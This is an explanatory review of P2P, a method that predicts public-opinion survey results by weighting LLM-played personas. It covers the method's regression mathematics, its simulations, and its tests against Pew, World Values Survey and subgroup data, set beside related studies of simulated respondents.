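Finance researchers knew this formula long before. *Sparse and stable Markowitz portfolios* (Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues, 2007) applied the lasso to investment, where the weights are fractions of an investor's money and a negative weight is a short position, a bet that a price will fall. The paper showed that the lasso penalty amounts to a penalty on short positions and, if large enough, eliminates them.

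In the earlier pool of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), matching 60% and 70% exactly required a weight of −0.3 on the last proxy. If the weights must sum to one, minimising the first two terms of the objective gives that proxy a weight of 8α − 0.3. With α at 0.01, the weight is −0.22 and the predictions are 56% and 66%. Once α reaches 0.0375, the weight is zero and the predictions are 45% and 55%, the closest that non-negative weights can get to the targets. The much smaller α from the science run would leave the weight at about −0.29, so an α that small does little to keep the predictions inside the convex hull.

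Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, proved more generally that no convex penalty can favour sparse weights when the weights are non-negative and have a fixed sum. The sparsest choices put all the weight on one proxy, and averaging these choices over all the proxies gives equal weights. A convex penalty on an average of several choices is never higher than the average of their penalties, so the penalty for equal weights is no higher than the average penalty for a single proxy.

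Li and colleagues' simplest remedy is to fit non-negative weights that sum to one, without a penalty, and then set the weights below some threshold to zero. The researcher can choose the threshold by checking the error on data left out of the fitting. They advise against another common approach, which is to drop the requirement on the sum, run the lasso, and rescale the weights afterwards. In their experiments, this estimated the weights considerably less accurately than the fit without a penalty.

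Requiring non-negative weights can still make them sparse without a sparsity penalty. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* (2024) proves that among the best-fitting sets of non-negative weights with a fixed sum, at least one has at most d + 1 positive weights, the limit from Carathéodory's theorem. This holds even when the target lies outside the hull, because the closest reachable result is then on the hull's surface, where a weighted average needs only the proxies at the corners of one face. In the example, the closest result lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so (0, 0) gets a weight of zero.

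### How few proxies remain

In the example run on the science survey, 58 of the 300 proxies kept a non-zero weight. Wang and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, which left 107 proxies with non-zero weights. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared weights, so it tends to spread weight over proxies with similar answers.

The 58 is not typical. Across 42 runs, three for each of the 14 Pew surveys, the default method kept an average of 105.7 proxies, or more than a third of a full pool. Wang and colleagues repeated these runs with other versions of Stage 2, using the same personas. The average numbers of proxies kept were:

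| Version | With the penalty on totals | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personas only | 105.7 (default) | 43.7 |
| Reference respondent added | 51.9 | 44.3 |
| Constant added to every share | 60.4 | 40.5 |

The first row is consistent with the algebra. When nothing keeps the sum of the weights near one, shrinking a weight lowers the lasso penalty, so the lasso removes proxies as it normally does. The number of proxies kept falls by more than half, and the MSE on held-out questions hardly changes.

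The software may also explain part of the difference. Brodie and colleagues suspected that researchers had overlooked how sparse non-negative portfolios are because their algorithms stopped before most weights reached zero. A count of non-zero weights can include many tiny ones that a longer run would have eliminated, so a researcher who wants a short list of proxies to question again should check the size of the weights as well as the count.

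The reference respondent is an artificial pool member that spreads its answer evenly, giving each option 0.25 on a four-option question and 0.5 on a two-option question. Wang and colleagues describe it as an indifferent person who picks at random. They weight and penalise it like any other proxy, so it gives the sum of the absolute weights no extra freedom to shrink. It probably reduces the number of proxies because it supplies an exactly even spread by itself. Each persona picks one option per question, so matching that spread over dozens of questions would take many personas whose answers cancel out.

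When Wang and colleagues fitted weights for demographic subgroups of the Pew samples, the reference respondent's average weight was between 0.37 and 0.41. Because this respondent gives every option equal probability, a weight of 0.4 on it, with non-negative weights on everyone else, gives every option of a four-option question a predicted share of at least 10%. This is a handicap on questions where some answers are rare. On the full Pew samples, adding the reference respondent lowered the MSE slightly but did not improve EMD, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the default.

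They also sketch a version in which the lasso penalty would really select. It starts from an anchor, which is any reasonable first guess at the shares, and fits only the deviations from it. The prediction becomes

predicted share = (1 − Σ w_j) · anchor's share + Σ w_j · (proxy j's answer)

If the proxies' weights sum to 0.6, the anchor gets the remaining 0.4. The predicted shares therefore always total 100%, and the penalty on totals is unnecessary. The anchor's weight carries no penalty, so the penalty again falls when a proxy's weight shrinks, and the prediction moves towards the anchor. The anchor could be an even spread, the results of an earlier survey or, for a subgroup, the results for the whole population. Wang and colleagues leave building and testing this version to future work.

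### The parallel with synthetic control

Wang and colleagues relate their method to synthetic control, a technique economists use to estimate the effect of an event on a single place. The studies they cite include one on conflict in the Basque Country and one on California's tobacco control programme. To estimate the programme's effect on smoking, an economist needs to know how much Californians would have smoked without it. No single state is similar enough to serve as a comparison, so the economist takes a pool of states without such a programme, called donors, and weights them so that their combined smoking figures track California's in the years before the programme began. Applying the same weights to the donors' later figures gives an estimate of what California's would have been without the programme. The gap between this estimate and California's actual figures is the programme's estimated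 effect.

In P2P, the target population takes the place of California and the personas take the place of the donor states. The calibration questions correspond to the years before the programme, and the held-out questions to the years after. Both methods fit the weights on one set of results and then apply them to another.

The differences mostly make P2P's task harder. Donor states are real places with their own records, while a language model both writes the personas and answers for them. An economist usually follows one quantity, such as cigarette sales, from year to year, so a group of states that has tracked California for twenty years will probably track it the following year. Survey questions lack this continuity. A question on trust in medical researchers may be closely related to one on trust in nutritionists, but much less to one on government spending.

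Even in economics, Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the estimates are valid only when important practical requirements are met, and that applying the method mechanically, without regard to the context and the data, may give misleading results. P2P has the advantage that researchers can check its predictions directly, because a pollster has already asked the held-out questions, whereas an economist can never observe California without the programme.

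### Simulations with a known population

If a prediction doesn't match real answers, the pool may have lacked the right personas, or Stage 2 may have failed to find them. The mismatch alone doesn't show which, so Wang and colleagues ran three simulations in which they knew the population's exact make-up.

They used Stage 1 to create 300 personas for the science survey and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer as each of them. They then chose some of the personas at random to be the population and gave them random weights. The weighted average of the chosen personas' answers stood in for the published result, so the simulation used no human answers. They counted each of the 517 options as one observation and held out 15% for testing. They repeated every setting ten times.

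This design leaves out two difficulties of real surveys. The published result has no sampling error. More importantly, GPT-4o supplies both the population and the proxies, so opinions are related to one another in the same way in both. Predicting answers to new questions depends on that similarity. If GPT-4o exaggerates how strongly party affiliation goes with trust in scientists, the simulated population contains the same exaggeration, and the test will not reveal it.

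#### Finding the true members

In the first simulation, the population's members stayed in the pool and made up 30% of it. Wang and colleagues measured what proportion of the proxies with non-zero weights were members. Picking at random would give about 30%. They varied the number of observations per candidate from about 0.6 to 2.4 by removing questions or shrinking the pool.

The method identified the true members more accurately when it had more observations per candidate. When it had few, it gave weight to other personas who answered much like them, but its predictions for the held-out observations were only slightly worse. This is consistent with the theoretical result that the weights are not unique, since different weightings can produce similar predictions.

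Only 388 of the 517 shares are independent, so the fit has less information than the number of observations suggests. At the default ratio of 1.2 observations per candidate, there are about 0.9 independent shares for each unknown weight. The calibration data alone can't determine all the weights until there are about 1.3 observations per candidate.

The way Wang and colleagues raised the ratio probably helped as well. Halving the pool also halved the number of true members to find. In Li and colleagues' analysis of sparse non-negative weights, the guaranteed bound on the squared error in the weights grows in proportion to

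s · log(p) / n

where s is the number of true members, p is the size of the pool and n is the number of observations. Under their conditions, doubling the pool from 300 to 600 candidates raises this quantity by only 12%, but doubling the number of true members doubles it. A real population, with millions of members and no sparse make-up to discover, is far from the situation in which recovery works best.

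#### Replacing the true members

The second simulation is closer to how P2P would be used. Wang and colleagues removed the population's members from the pool, so Stage 2 had to reproduce the results using other personas. With a pool of only ten proxies, Stage 2 reached an average MSE of 0.0067 on the test observations and an R² of 0.93. R² is the proportion of the variation in the real shares that the predictions account for. With larger pools, R² levelled off at 0.99. With the full pool but only 13 observations for fitting, the MSE was 0.0019 and R² was 0.98.

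Wang and colleagues call this accuracy unsurprising. They had split one set of personas at random into population and proxies, so both groups covered the same range of opinions and the pool was bound to cover the target, at least approximately. When the population consists of real people, whether the pool covers the target is the main uncertainty.

A rough calculation shows how much the random split contributes. R² equals 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the real shares, so an MSE of 0.0067 with an R² of 0.93 implies a variance of about 0.096. The average share is 129/517, or 0.25. From these two figures, the average of p(1−p), the quantity that determines the error of a random draw, is about 0.09. Suppose that 90 of the 300 personas formed the population, as in the first simulation, and the other 210 were the proxies. If someone had simply averaged the 210 proxies, with no fitting,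 the expected squared error would have been about

0.09 × (1/90 + 1/210) ≈ 0.0015

for equally weighted members, and somewhat more for unequal weights like those Wang and colleagues used. The fit with 13 observations had an error of 0.0019. Its success therefore says almost nothing about what regression can learn from 13 observations, because an unfitted average of the same proxies would have done about as well.

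The result with ten proxies is better evidence that fitting the weights helps. By the same calculation, an unweighted average of ten random proxies would have an error of about 0.010, so fitting removed about a third of the error.

The simulated population was also probably unusually easy to predict. With a variance of 0.096, two members drawn at random would give the same answer to a question roughly 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 30% in a population that splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. When most personas pick the same option, nearly any set of weights predicts the result well.

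#### Making the pool too uniform or too varied

The third simulation replaces the random split with one that deliberately makes the proxies differ from the population. Wang and colleagues sorted the personas' modes by how varied the answers within each mode were, then grouped the modes into three tiers containing 71, 92 and 137 personas. For each round, they drew a population of 30 personas from one tier, then drew 30 proxies from the remaining personas, starting with the least varied modes and adding more varied ones step by step. They compared the two groups using the ratio of the proxies' average question entropy to the population's. A ratio below 1 means the proxies' answers are less varied.

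Predictions were poor in pools with low ratios, such as about 0.5, because no weights could produce opinions that the proxies didn't express. Accuracy improved as the ratio approached 1. Above 1, the error rose only very slightly, even at ratios around 1.67. Wang and colleagues suggest that very varied proxies introduce differences unrelated to the population's, which the regression can fit as if they were useful signal when data are limited.

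This lopsided result supports seeking variety in Stage 1, since too much variety does little harm while too little makes the method fail. The support is weaker for real surveys, because the simulated population consisted of GPT-4o personas, and adding variety to the pool added more of the opinions that such personas hold. With a human population, a pool can have high entropy because its members disagree in ways that people don't, and still lack a combination of views that many people share.

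Wang and colleagues caution against relying on entropy alone. Where individual human answers are available, they suggest using the entropy of those answers to guide how varied the pool should be. Question entropy depends only on the share of people who pick each option, so the published results for the calibration questions are enough to calculate it. Stage 1 could then stop adding dissenters on questions where the public agrees, but the pool would no longer be independent of the population it is meant to match.

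## Tests of weighted proxies against real surveys

In the simulations, GPT-4o answered for both the population and the proxies, so the pool was almost certain to contain the opinions needed to represent the population. That isn't guaranteed with real people, so Wang and colleagues tested P2P on 14 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, on subjects from guns to family life, and then on surveys of other places, topics and years.

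### Fourteen Pew surveys

The 14 surveys have between 67 and 139 questions each. Holding out 15% of the questions leaves only about 10 to 21 test questions per survey, so the average over all 14 surveys is more reliable than the result for any one.

To check whether P2P's way of building a pool matters, Wang and colleagues applied the same weighting step to two simpler pools of 300 personas. They built one by prompting a model to write diverse personas, telling it only the survey's topic, and the other by drawing personas at random from PERSONA, a public set of 1,000 profiles derived from US census data. Google's Gemini-2.0-flash answered the questions for all three pools. The figures below are averages over the 14 surveys, with three runs of each method per survey.

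| Pool | MSE | 1 − JSD | EMD | Question entropy | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2P | 0.014 | 0.830 | 0.066 | 0.53 | $0.80 |
| Personas prompted by topic | 0.025 | 0.771 | 0.085 | 0.45 | $0.70 |
| Census-based personas | 0.029 | 0.759 | 0.091 | 0.43 | $1.30 |

P2P had the lowest mean squared error on every survey. Its error was 41% lower on average than that of the better of the other two pools, with a reduction of 17% on a survey about communities and 61% on one about trust in science. Its error ranged from 0.008 on the surveys about misinformation and global attitudes to 0.022 on the survey about automation.

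The census-based pool did worst. The regression gives each persona a new weight, which discards the pool's original mix of ages, races and incomes. The result therefore shows only that these profiles gave the regression a less useful set of answers to combine, not that matching the census is harmful.

Wang and colleagues attribute P2P's advantage to variety, and its pool had the highest entropy on every survey. This agrees with the simulations, where pools that were too uniform failed. But entropy did not reliably predict which of the other two pools did better. On the surveys about communities, the economy and America in 2050, the census-based personas gave more varied answers than the topic-prompted ones but had larger errors.

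Changing the model that plays the personas raises the same doubt. On the science survey, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model than Gemini-2.0-flash, produced almost the same entropy (0.446 against 0.445) but nearly twice the error (0.0165 against 0.0087). A locally run Qwen model had an entropy of only 0.19, yet its error of 0.0209 was slightly lower than that of GPT-4.1-nano, which had an entropy of 0.40. The error evidently also depends on which opinions the personas combine, which entropy doesn't measure.

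Choosing personas with more varied descriptions didn't help either. Personas with very different descriptions can still give the same answers. Wang and colleagues expanded each of the simpler pools to 1,000 personas, sorted them into 300 groups with similar text, and kept one from each. On the science survey, the error fell from 0.0285 to 0.0266 for the topic-prompted personas, which is within the normal variation between runs, and rose from 0.0362 to 0.0395 for the census-based ones.

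### One average American, a simple average and a weighted pool

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler way of using the same model on the science survey, having Gemini-2.0-flash answer as an average US adult. Its answers hardly varied from run to run (average entropy 0.016), and the MSE was 0.0918.

A simple average of P2P's 300 personas had an MSE of 0.0332, and fitting weights to the same pool reduced it to 0.0087. Both figures come from a set of three runs separate from the main comparison, where the weighted pool had an MSE of 0.0110 on this survey. Using either weighted figure, weighting removed at least two-thirds of the error.

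In the simulations, an unfitted average would have done about as well as some of the fits. The large gap between the two here suggests that the personas hold opinions in quite different proportions from real Americans, and that the calibration questions give the regression enough information to correct much of this. Weighting couldn't make up for a poor pool of personas, though, since the topic-prompted ones still had an error of 0.029 after weighting, only a little lower than the error of P2P's personas without weighting.

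The difference between 0.0087 and 0.0110 also makes smaller effects hard to judge. Question patching, which adds personas to divide opinion on the most uniform questions, raised entropy, but its effect on accuracy is too small to separate from the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues compare an error of 0.0114 without patching to 0.0087 with it and conclude that patching helps, but the main runs also used patching and had an error of 0.0110. Switching off both patching and the attributes drawn from the survey as a whole gave an error of 0.0128, which is somewhat better evidence that attributes written for the survey are useful.

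Increasing the size of the pool reduced the error only up to a point. Pools of 110 and 130 personas had errors of 0.0144 and 0.0167. For pools of 170 to 450 personas, errors ranged from 0.0080 to 0.0140 with no clear trend.

### What an error of 0.014 means

The square root of 0.014 is about 0.12, so a typical prediction differs from the real share by about 12 percentage points. The weighted pool's most popular option also differed from the real one on about a third of the held-out questions.

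Another way to interpret the error is to ask how many real people would do as well. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, and what follows is a rough calculation. If a pollster draws k people at random and counts their answers, the expected squared error on an option with a real share of p is p(1−p)/k. For a question with K options, adding up p(1−p) gives

1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K²)

This is largest when opinion splits evenly, so that every share is 1/K, and it then equals 1 − 1/K. Dividing by K gives the average per option. The science survey has about four options per question, and for K = 4 the average is

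(1 − 1/4) / 4 = 0.1875

The expected MSE for k random people is therefore at most 0.1875/k. Setting this equal to 0.014 gives k = 13.4, so about 14 people would do as well as P2P.

With four options per question, it would take at most fourteen randomly chosen people. Fewer are needed when opinion is lopsided, because a random sample then predicts answers more accurately. If the real shares are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, for example, the average of p(1−p) is 0.119, and nine people would be enough.

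The same conversion gives these figures for the science survey:

| Method | MSE | Typical miss (points) | Random people needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model answering as the average American | 0.0918 | 30 | about 2 |
| Simple average of P2P's pool | 0.0332 | 18 | about 6 |
| Weighted pool, main comparison | 0.0110 | 10 | about 17 |
| Weighted pool, comparison with simple average | 0.0087 | 9 | about 22 |

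By this comparison, the weighted pool looks weak next to even a very small poll, but asking it new questions takes less work. The pollster would have to find 14 people truly at random, persuade them all to answer, and go back to them with every new question. With the proxies, a model can answer a new question as each persona for a few cents at most, and the researcher applies the weights already fitted. A whole survey of about 100 questions costs 80 cents. But P2P also needs the population's answers to the calibration questions, which a pollster had to collect from a large sample.

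With 100 random people, a poll's expected MSE falls to 0.0019 or less, while enlarging the proxies' pool from 170 personas to 450 brought no steady improvement. Random sampling errors have no consistent direction, so several small polls can be combined into a better one. But if a language model misjudges a whole population's views on a subject, every run will tend to repeat the mistake.

### Britain and Hong Kong

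Pew's panel covers only the United States, so Wang and colleagues used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered 66 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022, to test other populations. They ran P2P separately for the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong, and told the model that wrote the personas which place they should come from.

| Place | MSE | EMD | Most popular option correct |
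|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.015 | 0.107 | 67% |
| Great Britain | 0.014 | 0.103 | 65% |
| Hong Kong | 0.024 | 0.142 | 58% |

The American result is close to the 0.014 on the Pew surveys, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that P2P doesn't depend on peculiarities of Pew's questions. But the EMD for the United States was higher on the WVS (0.107) than on the Pew surveys (0.066), so the predictions put people further from their real positions on the answer scale. MSE can fail to reflect this because it ignores the order of the options and its squared gaps tend to be small when answers are spread over many options.

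They connect the weaker result for Hong Kong to earlier findings that language models match public opinion better in the West than elsewhere. To test whether Hong Kong required its own personas, they reused the American personas' answers and fitted new weights to Hong Kong's results. The reweighted American pool had a lower average error than the pool written for Hong Kong.

This is possible because the weighting uses only the personas' answers, whatever their supposed nationality. Across all options, the American and Hong Kong shares correlate at 0.85, so on most questions, plenty of American personas give the answers needed to match Hong Kong. The regression only has to change the proportions of those answers. The American pool was also more varied, with an entropy of 0.572 compared with 0.548.

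The advantage often disappeared on the questions where the two populations differ most. Suppose 70% of people in Hong Kong choose an option that only 15 of the 300 American personas choose. To match that share with non-negative weights, the regression must give those 15 personas 70% of the total weight. But the same weights apply to every other question, where they make the fit worse. The regression therefore gives the 15 personas less weight and underestimates the share who choose that option. A pool written for Hong Kong may contain more personas who choose it, and that pool was often more accurate on these questions.

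Variety may not explain why the American pool did better on average. Entropy differed by about 0.02 between runs of the same method, nearly as much as it differed between the two pools. Gemini may be better at answering as Americans than as people from Hong Kong, which would make the American personas' combinations of opinions more realistic. Wang and colleagues also found that predictions from both pools leaned towards the American results and generally became less accurate as the difference between the populations grew.

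An average error over all questions mostly reflects what the two populations have in common. Neither pool did well on the questions where Hong Kong and American opinions differ, which matter most to someone who wants to understand those differences.

### Predicting answers on a new topic

Splitting the questions at random makes the held-out ones fairly easy to predict, because surveys often ask the same thing about several institutions or professions, and some of these near-duplicates usually end up among the calibration questions. A harder test is to fit the weights on some topics and predict answers on another.

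Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tested simulated answers against the World Values Survey (WVS). They used a different approach, supervised fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on examples with known answers. Given a question and a country, the model assigns a probability to each answer option, and training adjusts the model until these probabilities are close to the shares of people in that country who chose each option. They trained on 150 questions of various kinds in 46 countries, checked progress on 35 questions about religion and ethics, and tested on questions about political interest and political culture.

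Wang and colleagues split the questions the same way. For each of their three places, they fitted P2P's weights on the general, religious and ethical questions and used them to predict answers to the political ones.

| Place | MSE, random split | MSE, new topic | 1 − JSD, new topic | Most popular option correct, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 63% |
| Great Britain | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.742 | 49% |
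| Hong Kong | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.712 | 50% |

The error rose by nearly half for the United States and by about three-quarters for Britain. It rose by only 17% for Hong Kong, where it was already high.

Wang and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model had a 1 − JSD of 0.777 and found the most popular option 43% of the time. They describe P2P's performance as comparable and say it used less than 3% as much training data for each place. But the 0.777 is an average over 46 countries, so it doesn't show how the fine-tuned model did in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong. Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models, and 0.777 is the score of only one. The best reached 0.800 on the same questions and countries.

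Cao and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B-Base, a small open model, without any fine-tuning. They gave it the question and the country, read off its probabilities for the options, and got a score of 0.749. That is also an average over 46 countries, but it is as high as P2P's best result for any of the three places. So there is no clear sign that, on a new topic, P2P's personas and weights work better than asking a small model directly. The choice of model matters a great deal, since the version trained to follow instructions scored only 0.585.

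Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem of new topics either. For a group of middle-income countries left out of the training, the instruction-following model scored 0.890 on questions it had seen for other countries, but 0.784 on political questions, which it hadn't seen. Cao and colleagues also found that every model they tested predicted smaller differences between countries than those in the real surveys. They advise against relying on language models, fine-tuned or not, to simulate survey results for now.

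Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a stress test outside the method's intended use. They call it a strong assumption, for both people and models, that political attitudes can be inferred from answers about other subjects.

### Predicting the answers of subgroups

If one pool can represent both the United States and Hong Kong, it should also be able to represent Republicans, college graduates or Southerners, with different weights for each. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with a model built for that purpose.

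In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how 22 American subgroups answer survey questions. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains about 70,000 results, mostly from Pew surveys, each giving one subgroup's answers to one question. They tested the models on Pew surveys left out of training and measured the error with Wasserstein distance, the form of EMD that divides by the length of the answer scale.

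The fine-tuned models' answers were between 0.094 and 0.106 away from the real answers, compared with 0.138 for the best model prompted without fine-tuning. For reference, an even spread over all the options had a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of the real respondents had a distance of 0.031, which reflects only chance differences in who was sampled.

Wang and colleagues tested P2P on 208 held-out questions from 13 of these surveys. They used two sets of models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, and several versions of the weighting step.

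| Method | Wasserstein distance | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| P2P, default | 0.121–0.123 | 0.025–0.027 |
| P2P with reference respondent | 0.110–0.113 | 0.018–0.019 |
| Best version of P2P | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| SubPOP model | 0.107 | 0.018 |

With its default settings, P2P did clearly worse than the SubPOP model. Some changes to the weighting step removed most or all of the gap. The best version used OpenAI's models, dropped the penalty that keeps predicted totals near 100%, and added a constant to every predicted share. But it was the best of eight combinations on the test questions, so its score probably overstates how well the method works.

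The two methods also had different information. P2P fitted its weights to each subgroup's real answers in the same survey it was tested on. The SubPOP model was trained on the subgroups' answers to other surveys, but not to the one it was predicting. A researcher with no data from a new survey could therefore still use the SubPOP model, but not P2P. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat the SubPOP model as an outside reference rather than a competitor.

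Neither method comes close to matching a fresh sample of people. P2P's distances of 0.107 to 0.123 are between a third and a half of the way from the reference distance for an even spread to the one for a real resample. This comparison is approximate because Suh and colleagues calculated the reference distances on a larger set of about 500 questions.

Part of P2P's improvement came from the reference respondent, the random answerer, which took more than a third of the total weight on average. To see why a random answerer helps, suppose 70% of a subgroup says yes to a question and the weighted personas predict 90%. The squared gap is 0.04. Giving the reference respondent a weight of 0.4 and the personas 0.6 changes the prediction to

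0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

which reduces the squared gap to 0.0016. Language model personas often agree too much, so moving every prediction towards an even split removes many large errors. The correction is the same for Republicans as for Democrats, though, and it supplies no information about what makes either group different.

A second test shows the problem more clearly. It used 16 held-out questions from an earlier wave of the WVS and ten American subgroups. P2P's MSE was between 0.009 and 0.013 in every version, compared with 0.025 for the SubPOP model, which was at a disadvantage because Suh and colleagues had trained it on Pew's surveys and not on the WVS. More importantly, Wang and colleagues also predicted every subgroup's answers with a single set of weights, fitted to the answers of all Americans in the later wave. This worked about as well as separate weights fitted to each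 subgroup's own answers from the earlier wave. With the reference respondent in the pool, the MSE was 0.0092 for the single set and 0.0088 for the separate weights. In the default version, the single set did slightly better, at 0.0123 compared with 0.0127.

So on this test P2P could predict the subgroups' answers about equally well without distinguishing between the subgroups. Its low error mostly shows that the subgroups' answers were close to the national result, or that the weights failed to capture how they differ. Suh and colleagues checked whether their own model distinguished between groups by asking it about one education group and comparing its prediction with the real answers of another. After fine-tuning, the mismatch was larger for groups further apart in education, as it is among real people. Before fine-tuning, the mismatch did not follow this pattern.

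Wang and colleagues suggest using P2P as a benchmark of this kind. It needs no information about people's age, sex or income, so a method that collects such details or needs expensive training should have to predict better than P2P to justify the extra effort.

### Rebuilding an earlier survey

P2P should also have to beat simpler alternatives, and the clearest such test is estimating past opinion. When a pollster adds a question to a long-running survey, nobody knows how people would have answered it in earlier years. Wang and colleagues propose using proxies to estimate those answers. The researcher builds the pool of proxies from the recent survey, fits their weights to the earlier population's answers to questions that both surveys asked, and has the proxies answer the new question.

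The test used American results from the sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, which share 125 questions. It treated some of these questions as missing from the earlier wave, predicted the answers, and compared them with the real ones. It fitted the weights on 5 to 72 of the other shared questions and was repeated with ten random selections and three pools.

A very simple alternative to proxies is to assume that opinion didn't change and copy the later wave's real result. When the researchers used all 72 shared questions, the methods compared as follows on the 16 test questions:

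| Method | MSE | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P2P, weights fitted to the earlier wave | 0.0097 | 9.8 |
| Copying the later wave's results | 0.0036 | 6.0 |
| Later wave's results plus a modelled change | 0.0032 | 5.7 |

An error of 0.0097 is lower than P2P's average on the Pew surveys but more than two and a half times the error from copying. The default version of P2P did slightly worse, at 0.0110. Increasing the number of shared questions from 5 to 72 lowered the error only from 0.0122 to 0.0097, so more data would have to help a great deal to close the gap with copying.

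The third method in the table uses proxies only to predict how opinion differed between the two waves. It starts from the later result and adds a weighted sum of the proxies' answers:

earlier share = later share + w_1·d_1k + w_2·d_2k + … + w_J·d_Jk

Here the weights sum to zero, so the shares for each question still total 100%. For example, a weight of 0.05 on a proxy that says yes and −0.05 on one that says no raises the predicted yes share by 5 percentage points. The regression fits the weights to the changes on the shared questions. The proxies no longer have to reproduce stable opinions, because the later result already includes them.

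This reduced error by 12% compared with copying. The typical miss fell only from 6.0 to 5.7 percentage points, and every repetition used the same 16 questions. The reduction was 23% on another set of questions, whose wording P2P had used to build the pool. With only five shared questions to learn from, the method was still slightly more accurate than copying on both sets.

Wang and colleagues consider modelling the change the sounder approach. If a question has been asked in another year, the old result is a much better guide than a weighted pool. For questions that nobody has ever asked, a researcher must either rely on the proxies alone or survey some people.

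## Independent studies of simulated respondents

Wang and colleagues were testing their own method, but other teams have studied since 2023 whether language models answer surveys as people do. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, trace this research to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of participants in the American National Election Studies. The model's answers matched the real spread of opinion reasonably well. A year later, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt and the date of the test. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure these flaws more precisely, and several try to correct them.

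### Personas are easier to predict than people

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built a persona from the recorded details of each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes: the respondent's country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and how strongly the respondent identified with each of 21 values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The models received each question separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

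Suchecki and Florès then used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes and tested it on respondents left out of the fitting. The attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

A high percentage could simply mean that a model's answers vary little to begin with. The same results therefore also need a common scale, on which the total variance of people's answers is 1:

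| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Predictable from the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

These attributes leave most of the variation in people's opinions unexplained. Gemini's personas show less than a third of this unexplained variation, and GPT-5-mini's show less than a fifth. Asking GPT-5-mini to answer again as the same persona doesn't make up for the missing variation, since the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people.

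The personas answer much like a typical person with the same attributes. Their answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated average answer for people with those attributes, compared with 0.44 for the real respondents' own answers. The personas' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26, respectively, with those of the particular person each persona described.

Even if half the variation in people's answers came from careless answering, which no list of attributes can predict, the attributes would account for only 38% of the rest, about half the figure for the models. The layout of the prompt is harder to rule out as a partial cause. Suchecki and Florès didn't vary the order, so the 21 values always came last, immediately before the question. These values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared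 with a third in people's.

A weighted pool doesn't need its personas to match particular people, so the low individual correlations aren't a problem in themselves. A more serious problem is that the personas' opinions on different questions are less independent than people's. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many separate dimensions the answers vary along, using a measure that would be 15 if all the questions were unrelated and 1 if every answer followed from a single trait. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The personas' opinions come in fewer combinations, so a regression has fewer distinct sets of answers to weight.

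### Opinions that go together too often

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared how people and language models combine opinions, using three American surveys with 622, 856 and 1,284 respondents. They gave the models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, had correlations 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as those in the real answers, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Political scientists since Converse have found that only politically engaged people tend to hold such consistent opinions, but almost all the simulated respondents did.

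Bang and colleagues tested whether reweighting the personas would help, and compared the results with a sampler that uses no language model. For each simulated Democrat, the sampler answers each question by drawing at random from real Democrats' answers to it, and it does the same for Republicans and independents. Apart from party, it contains no information about which opinions go together. The table shows how far each method's correlations were from people's, so lower is better. The second column gives the error of another sample of real people, which is the best result we could expect from a simulation.

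| Survey | Real people | Sampler | Qwen personas | Qwen, reweighted | Gemma personas | Gemma, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, finance, taxes and other policy | 1.10 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Federal spending | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Reweighting changed almost nothing, but this test doesn't isolate the effect of weighting because Bang and colleagues had also adjusted the personas' answers to match the real shares within each party.

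Personas played by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, did better than the sampler on all three surveys, though only slightly on the General Social Survey. Personas played by Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Google's open model, did worse than the sampler on all three. The sampler makes opinions too independent of one another, but Gemma has a larger error in the opposite direction.

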